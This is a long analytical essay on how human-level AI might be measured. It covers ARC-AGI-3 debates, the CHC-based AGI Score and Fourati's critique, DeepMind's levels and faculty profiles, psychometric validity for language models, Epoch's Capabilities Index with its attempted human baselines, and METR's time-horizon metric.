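Part of the confusion came from comparing scores obtained with different harnesses. Many reports, including one by TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than Sol's score. But other measures didn't show a similar leap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same as Sol.

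Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of AGI. He said he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to settle the matter.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

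Critics of AI sceptics have long complained that whenever a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, people decide that it didn't. Chollet answered in 2019 that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning new skills across a broad range of tasks. His argument gives a good reason to discount skill at chess, but not Astra's result, because he designed the ARC tests to be that kind of task.

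ARC Prize has also written that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". When it released its human data, it called the dataset the "receipt" showing that AGI did not yet exist. A reader could reasonably have taken these statements as a promise to announce AGI once AI systems closed the gap with humans in that data.

ARC Prize replies that passing was only ever a necessary condition. A system that can't learn games that ordinary people learn in ten minutes isn't human-level, but one that can learn them might still fail at something else. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which predates Astra by months, supports this reading by describing the gap between AI and humans as a moving target that requires new versions of the test. The games also leave out a great deal. They have fixed rules and definite goals, they involve no language, and most people finish or give up within twenty minutes. ARC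 Prize is therefore right that passing isn't sufficient, and on that point the charge mostly fails.

Reaching 100% on the public games can't be necessary for matching the average person, because a system exactly as capable as the average tester would score around 48%. It comes closer to being necessary under ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Every game was finished by at least one person, so an AGI in that sense should be able to finish all of them.

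Each test sets a necessary condition for human-level AI, but the series need not end, because ARC Prize can follow each success with a harder test. One natural stopping point is when designers can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That would be a good sign of human-level AI, but it isn't a value on any of the three scales, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend to it.

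In September 2026 ARC Prize said it was considering two subjects for its next benchmark: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and open-ended innovation. Members of the public could set the human baseline for all three existing tests because the puzzles needed no special training. Few of those people could improve an AI system or make an original discovery in a 90-minute session, so a test of those abilities would probably need experts to set the baseline.

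## Scoring AI on a profile of human cognitive abilities

The ARC tests mainly measure how well a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, so a high score doesn't show what else the system can do. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which abilities make up human intelligence, and some AI researchers now use those findings as a checklist. These researchers test a system on each ability separately and compare its performance with people's.

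### Abilities that psychologists found in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on some pairs of tests are more strongly correlated than others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably knows a lot of history, but may be only slightly better than average at rotating shapes in their head. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding a small set of underlying abilities that would explain such correlations.

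The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, combines many of these analyses into a three-level hierarchy. The lowest level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and processing speed. The top level contains a single general factor, *g*, which represents the tendency of all the scores to rise together. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow CHC, explicitly or implicitly.

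The theory describes how people differ. If everyone were equally good at remembering what happened yesterday, scores on a test of it wouldn't correlate with anything, and factor analysis would find no such ability. An AI system might lack an ability that everyone has equally, so a checklist for AI may need items that a human intelligence test can leave out.

### The AGI Score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of the paper's 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, is a leading proponent of CHC, but the paper refers readers to published criticism of it.

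Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from CHC's broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They described tasks for each one, such as finding the missing letter in "do_r", reversing a list of numbers, recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system's scores on the ten abilities add up to its *AGI Score*, and a system with 100% counts as AGI.

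Evaluators themselves grade the system's performance on each task, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. They should rephrase questions in case a developer trained the system on them. This makes the score harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but two evaluators can give the same system different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one educated person, not with the combined expertise of all educated people. They leave out physical skills and don't try to predict which jobs AI will automate. A score of 100% is still a high standard for an individual because it requires mastery of every task on the list. They say it represents a "highly proficient" person rather than just anyone with a college degree.

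They published profiles for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds and most visual tasks |
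| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts and some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, rhythm, music and some aspects of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

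The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58% in some places and 57% in others. The one-point difference comes from working memory, where the summary lists 5 points but the detailed scores (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combining them) add up to 4. The correct total is therefore 57%, which is also the figure on Hendrycks and colleagues' website.

In August 2026 the website still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples. The profiles describe AI as it was in 2025 and may be badly out of date for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

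GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Neither model could store new information long-term. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a user has to explain the context again in every interaction.

Extending a straight line through the two totals gives another 15 points a year and AGI around 2028, while the same method keeps memory storage at zero forever. Two data points can't support either forecast, but comparing them shows why extrapolating the total is risky. The total could rise steadily and then stop at 90% because one ability had never improved.

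### What the average hides

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that adding up ability scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. In the earlier three-task example, likewise, the AI's average was above the human average despite a very poor result on the third task.

The AGI Score avoids the worst form of this problem because no ability can earn more than 10 points. A system that is far better than people at mathematics gets no extra credit to offset a bad memory. To reach the 100% threshold, a system must get full marks on every ability on the list. Fourati's objection applies to scores below 100%, where the method of combining the ability scores determines how far from human level a system appears to be.

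Two alternatives to the arithmetic mean are the geometric mean and the minimum. For ten abilities, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of their scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is the lowest score. The table applies all three to the published profiles, with each ability expressed as a percentage of full marks. The third row uses a hypothetical improvement that Fourati also considers, in which GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% and nothing else changes.

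| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with some memory storage | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Human mark | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to human level by the arithmetic mean but at zero by the other two measures. The hypothetical improvement in memory adds only three points to the arithmetic mean but 54 to the geometric mean. GPT-5's nine abilities other than memory storage have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, so the zero for memory storage accounts for almost all of the disagreement between the two methods.

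Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would be seriously impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total score. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is a good reason not to add the separate ability scores into a total.

Fourati doesn't recommend the minimum either, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. The proposed compromise starts from a formula that includes all these averages:

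M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The *s* values are the scores for each ability. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Lower values of *p* penalize weak abilities more, and M(p) approaches the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

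These results depend on how the formula treats zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, so the published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% rather than 0%. Replacing each zero with 1% of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean to 39% and the combined measure from 24% to about 36%. The measure is therefore very sensitive to the difference between a memory score of 1% and one of a millionth, which a tester could easily miss.

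Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because the percentages are on different scales. The average person scored 60% in ARC Prize's tests, so 18% on ARC-AGI-2 is almost a third of the average human score, while 24% on Fourati's measure is less than a quarter of the human-level score.

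The stricter averages also depend on how finely the checklist divides human ability. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one of its components, *adaptation*, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Seven of the ten abilities contain at least one component on which GPT-5 scores zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues had made each component a separate ability, fixing GPT-5's memory wouldn't have lifted the minimum or the geometric mean above zero.

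Fourati argues that severe imbalances between human abilities usually go with impairment, but a well-educated person who was born deaf would score close to zero for auditory processing. Taking the minimum score would put this person at about the same level as GPT-5, which is absurd. Full marks on all ten abilities can't be necessary for human-level intelligence if plenty of intelligent people don't have them.

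### Levels set by percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind has proposed two frameworks that compare systems with the distribution of human performance rather than with a description of one educated adult. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues separate *performance* (how well a system does a task) from *generality* (the range of tasks it does that well), and define five levels of performance.

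| Level | Standard | Example on a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

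A general system earns a level by meeting that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. It was Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but not at most. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, was the closest match to what many people had meant by AGI.

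The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of literate people who are fluent in English. This is sensible for a single task, but it sets a much higher standard for a general system than "50th percentile" suggests. If the tasks include speaking Finnish, reading X-rays and drafting contracts, a Competent AGI has to match the median Finnish speaker, the median radiologist and the median lawyer. No individual can match the median skilled adult on most tasks. Depending on the tasks chosen, the system might need a breadth of skill closer to the combined expertise that the AGI Score is designed to exclude.

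Morris and colleagues don't provide the list of tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't consistently good at everything. They describe a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. One task that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system hasn't reached a level. Showing that it has is harder, and they suggest accepting the claim once the remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice.

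The framework therefore provides a vocabulary for human-level AI but doesn't measure it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes Levels of AGI, the AGI Score and the ARC tests as three different quantities. That seems right, so a system could be human-level on one and well short on another without any error in the testing.

### A profile against the human distribution

DeepMind's newer framework includes a plan for collecting data on human performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that earlier proposals don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The second criticism applies to the AGI Score, because its 100% mark is based on a description of a proficient adult rather than the measured performance of a specified group of adults.

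Their list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. *Metacognition* is a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking, and *executive functions* include planning and suppressing unhelpful responses. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

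The testing procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many private tasks for each faculty, with an independent organization checking the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems get the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

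Percentiles don't depend on how a test's scale is spaced, so they avoid one of the problems with the vertical axis of capability graphs. But they can't show how far ahead a system is once it beats everyone.

Burnell and colleagues keep the ten percentiles as a profile instead of combining them into one number. They say that a system below the median on one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, and that a system above the median on all ten would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample.

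That is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. There could be many people who score below the system on nine faculties but beat it on the tenth. Few people, though, are above the median on all ten. If the scores were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be. If they followed a normal distribution and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. A system that met this standard would therefore be more consistently capable than the great majority of people, so the standard is too strict a test of whether a system matches a typical adult.

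Scoring at the 99th percentile on every faculty supports a much firmer conclusion. At most 1% of people can beat such a system on any one faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on one or more of the ten. Burnell and colleagues still advise further scrutiny before concluding much from such a profile, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

All the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Existing benchmarks have large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so a developer's training data may contain the answers. Scoring a faculty also requires combining the results of its tasks into one number, and a simple average could hide a missing ability within the faculty, as it does in the AGI Score.

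Even a complete profile would leave some things out. Burnell and colleagues don't treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it throughout. They also exclude *propensities*, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks. Creativity has no separate score because people disagree about how to judge it. Developers would still have to test a system on the particular job they want to use it for.

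### Memory aids and other workarounds

The two checklists treat tools differently, which could change how an AI is judged on memory. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term storage by giving it a huge amount of text every time or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions". They argue that these methods are expensive, fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context, and create an illusion of general ability.

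Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. For memory, they ask only how much information the system keeps track of, for how long and how accurately, and they deliberately leave open how the memory should work. So a system that reliably recalled last week's conversation by searching a transcript would get credit for remembering it.

They recognize that letting an AI system use tools can go too far. A system that looks up historical events on the internet isn't showing any knowledge of history, and a person with internet access could do the same. They propose giving the human participants the same tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison fair, but the test may then measure how well people and AI systems use a search engine.

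When deciding whether an AI is human-level, it makes more sense to judge its memory by what it allows the system to do. If a system that searches its notes can learn a job over several months as well as a new employee, it hardly matters that its memory isn't more humanlike. A test of that ability would also identify systems that can't do this, without anyone having to decide whether their memory is genuine. A short test, such as asking for yesterday's grocery list, wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

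### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Before psychologists rely on a test, they check it on a representative sample of the people it is meant for. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that they look at *reliability*, whether the test gives consistent results, and *validity*, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A reliable test can still be invalid. These checks involve only people, so they don't establish that the test works for machines.

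Comparing two groups also requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists often model a score like this:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The *loading* is how much the score rises with each unit of the underlying ability, and the *intercept* is the score of someone with an ability of zero. Strong invariance requires the intercept, the loading and the typical size of the noise to be the same in both groups. A weaker form requires only equal loadings.

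Suppose a test has a loading of 10 for both people and AI systems, but an intercept of 20 for people and 60 for AI systems, perhaps because the systems have seen many similar questions. Ignoring noise, a score of 70 then means an ability of 5 in a person but only 1 in an AI system. If the loadings differed too, even comparing how much the two groups had improved would be misleading.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models are invalid without this property. Its demonstration uses a personality test, as does most of the other evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models. The models often agreed with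 both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five personality traits that the questionnaire finds in people, even when the usual consistency check gave good results. Other researchers found that models drift by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards socially desirable answers as a questionnaire goes on.

These failures concern how models describe themselves. For example, a model can agree with contradictory statements about its personality. The problem may be smaller for tests of ability, because a tendency to agree doesn't help a model solve an equation.

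Some evidence, however, suggests that ability tests don't measure the same thing in machines as in people. The simple programs that matched people on IQ tests in 2003 could do almost nothing else, so their scores didn't mean what the same scores mean in a person. Under reading and writing, GPT-4's profile shows full marks for composing text and none for recognizing letters, as in the "do_r" question. An adult who writes good essays can fill in that letter, but GPT-4 couldn't do so reliably because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. This shows that an item that is easy for people can be hard for a model, even within a single ability, though it isn't a formal test of invariance. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that many human tests might not be valid for computers.

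Supporters of these frameworks can reply that they care about what a system does and not how it does it, a principle both DeepMind papers adopt. On this view, a system can plan a trip whether or not it uses anything like a human planning ability, and a large enough collection of tasks doesn't need to measure a hidden trait. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish solving a dataset from solving the task it represents, and tell evaluators to try different questions.

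The reply works for the tasks that testers give, but less well when a few tasks have to stand for everything else an ability is supposed to cover. Psychologists have studied how such abilities go together in people, so we can infer that a person who learns the hidden rule in a card-sorting test will probably cope with a change of rules at work. Whether the same is true of an AI system is an empirical question. The reply is also harder for Hendrycks and colleagues to use than for DeepMind, because Hendrycks's group says it wants to find out whether a system has the underlying human abilities or only compensates for lacking them.

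Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for experiments that link each faculty to performance on real tasks. If a model's card-sorting score predicted how well it adapted to changes at work, employers could use the score even if the model didn't sort the cards the way people do. But the researchers would need to show that this link holds in AI systems, and they might have to check it again whenever developers changed how they built those systems.

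## One capability score fitted to many benchmarks

Psychologists identified the abilities on these checklists by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Epoch AI applies similar statistics to the benchmark scores of AI models, but gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of a profile. The index resembles the general version of Elo that Muehlhauser was looking for in 2013.

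A single benchmark can't show long-run progress because it can't distinguish weak models from very weak ones, and AI improves so fast that the benchmark may saturate within months. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

### From benchmark scores to a capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every AI model gets a *capability*, and every benchmark gets a *difficulty* and a *slope*. The expected score is

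score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, a smaller improvement takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.

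This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version of the calculation with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

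### A scale without a natural zero or unit

Capability affects the predicted scores only through the product of the slope and the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The data can't determine where zero is or how big a unit is, so someone has to choose both.

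Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test but warns that its absolute values are meaningless by themselves. Unlike an IQ of 100, which is the average for people, a score of 100 on the index doesn't correspond to any group of people. The index also has no maximum. Marking human level on it requires people's scores on the same benchmarks.

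### The frontier since GPT-4

The table shows how the best score has changed. The values come from Epoch pages published at different times, and they shift slightly whenever Epoch adds results and recalculates the scale.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
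| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in late October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were just behind them, both at 166.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI also finds that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024. The evidence for a sudden change is weaker than that figure makes it seem. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

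The trend has been steady enough to extrapolate for at least a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year on their scale. That is 13 to 16 points on the public index, depending on which of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases is set at 130. The frontier rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

### Groups of people on the same axis

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add the missing human level. It collected people's scores from published studies, grouped the people, and treated each group as another AI model in the calculation. The main analysis used only 30 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly technical and scientific ones.

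| Group | Capability | Scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on an exam covering many academic subjects (MMLU), 88% on school science, 80% on trivia |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 22% on graduate science questions outside their field (GPQA Diamond), 97% on school arithmetic problems, 40% on competition maths, 72% on computer tasks |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81% and 70% in two studies of GPQA Diamond, 90% on MMLU |
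| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on very hard maths (FrontierMath), 80% on finance questions |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on locating photographs, 90% on competition maths |

By this scale, AI passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. The lab calculated a score of 2.81 for GPT-5, the strongest model in its data, which put it slightly below the committee. That gap is only about four or five points on the public index, so newer models such as Astra have almost certainly passed the committee. The lab extended the trend and predicted that AI would reach the top performer in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

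That interval seems far too narrow for a mark that depends on two scores. One belongs to the top player at locating photographs and the other to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the "top performer" isn't a real person or even a group of similar people. Other entries have problems of their own:

- The committee's 80% on finance questions is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, which isn't a test score.
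- The 90% on MMLU for domain experts is an estimate by the people who made the test.
- The skilled generalists' 40% on competition maths comes from one computer science student. That score and the medallist's cover problems of every level, but the lab used them for the hardest level, where both people would probably do worse.

The lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores, and that the underlying studies differ in sample size, payment, time limits and access to tools. It advises treating the forecast with caution.

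A commenter on the lab's post objected that AI can't have surpassed average people, generalists and experts, because all of them are still employable. The lab replied that its claim covers only accuracy on closed technical questions, where human experts with limited time did worse than the leading models. That is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it means a model can score at the "domain expert" level without being able to do a domain expert's job. The lab agrees, because real work involves ambiguity, other people and long projects that benchmarks leave out.

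The lab's exclusion of eight benchmarks matters even more. It removed them because they are easy for people and hard for AI, which breaks the assumption that people and AI find the same tests difficult. Its list of such tests includes ARC-AGI-1, where it lists average people at 77%. General-purpose language models such as GPT-4 scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 at the end of 2023, so the claim that AI passed the average human in late 2022 depends on leaving out that test.

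When the lab put every benchmark back in, the average human scored above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Researchers had mostly given average people common-sense tests, which count as difficult in the calculation because AI used to fail them. They had mostly given skilled generalists hard science questions. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, whose score still seemed too high. The lab suspects that more data would solve the problem.

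More data would probably put the human groups in a sensible order, since experts should do at least as well as average people on nearly every test, but it wouldn't settle where people belong relative to AI.

### One group of people in two places

For example, suppose a common-sense test has a difficulty of 3 and a science test has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. These difficulties are fitted to the scores of AI models, which do worse on the common-sense test. A group of people scores 95% on the common-sense test and 30% on the science test.

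To place the people, we solve the formula for capability:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

The common-sense test puts people at 3 + ln(0.95/0.05), or about 5.9, and the science test puts the same people at 2 + ln(0.30/0.70), or about 1.2. The difference is 4.7 units. If the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, it would take more than eight years to close that gap.

Using both tests at once doesn't help much. The capability that minimizes the squared errors is about 3.5, which predicts that the people will score 62% on common sense and 82% on science. Both predictions are badly wrong, and they reverse which test the people find harder. An AI model with a capability of 3.5 would count as human-level by this mark even though it scored 33 percentage points lower than the people on common sense.

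Changing the slopes wouldn't fix this. With any positive slope, a score above 50% on the first test requires a capability above 3, and a score below 50% on the second requires a capability below 2, so no single number fits both scores. The formula can describe people only if they find the benchmarks difficult in roughly the same order as AI models do.

Perfect scores are also a problem. Three volunteers got every question right on VPCT, a test of visual physics. The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so this score alone would put the volunteers infinitely far up the scale. It shows that they are above the benchmark's difficulty, but not by how much.

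### The general factor among AI models

A single score summarizes AI models' benchmark results surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Epoch AI separately compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median for benchmarks from different categories was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

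Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations even between benchmarks that rank current models differently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses *principal component analysis* to look for what a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component accounts for about half the variation. All its listed weights are positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of how good a model is at everything. The analysis filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

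The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It has positive weights on tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Specialization of this kind can affect which model comes first. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra led the overall index with 166, it also set a record of 170 on an index made only from maths benchmarks. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

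Epoch considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't automatically make its models exceptional at maths.

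The contingent explanation gives no reason to expect people to fit the pattern, because people don't get their abilities from an AI developer's training programme. But even the deep explanation concerns only AI models. If three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on a common-sense test, and each gets the same score on a science test, the two tests correlate perfectly across the models. That correlation would be the same whether people scored 60% on both tests or 95% on one and 30% on the other. Psychologists found long ago that people's test scores also have a general factor, but people and models can each have a general factor and still differ in which tasks are hard for them.

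### Whether the axis has meaningful units

Epoch says its scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics who apply measurement theory to capability graphs reply that the equal spacing comes from the formula. Scores of 27%, 50% and 73% are evenly spaced in capability only because Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve. They chose it mainly for simplicity, and because benchmark scores generally follow an S-shape as computation grows. Another S-shaped curve might fit nearly as well and space the models differently.

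Even the logistic formula doesn't require a linear scale. Let *x* = e^capability and *d* = e^difficulty. The formula then becomes

score = x^slope / (x^slope + d^slope)

This predicts exactly the same scores from the same data. But a model that gains 0.55 units a year on the old scale multiplies its *x* by 1.73 every year, so the straight line on the graph becomes an exponential curve. No benchmark result could show that one graph is right and the other wrong.

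Even equal units of success on benchmark questions might not be equal units of general capability. Lewis objected to this gap between score and ability. The mix of benchmarks can also distort the trend. If test designers add maths and coding questions just as developers start training models for those skills, the index will rise faster without an equal gain in other skills. Ho and colleagues accept that their benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

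Defenders of the index can concede that its units aren't equal and still argue that it is useful. An *ordinal* scale, which only ranks models, can show that the frontier is rising and that one model is ahead of another. It can also support some claims about speed, if they are in units of time. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best model whose weights anyone can download scores about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis wouldn't change that lag. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, so later results can confirm or refute the scores that an index value of 160 predicts.

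This is a good defence of comparisons between AI models, and of a trend line that has predicted later scores. It doesn't work for the human mark, because an ordinal scale needs a consistent order. In the invented example, an AI model with a capability of 3 is below the people if we use the common-sense test to place them, and above them if we use the science test. Changing the benchmarks can therefore reverse the order of the model and the people, which rescaling the axis can't do.

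## The length of task an AI system can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability in human working time, which has a meaning outside the scale, unlike a point on Epoch's index. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. This scale looks promising for marking human-level AI because human performance defines it.

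### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of them, picking out the right kind of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing stock trades run much faster takes eight hours.

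Skilled people made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. They then had each AI model try every task about eight times and fitted a curve to its results:

success rate = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses, *t* is the length of the task, and β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Task length is based on how long people take, whereas Epoch's difficulties are based on AI scores.

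The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

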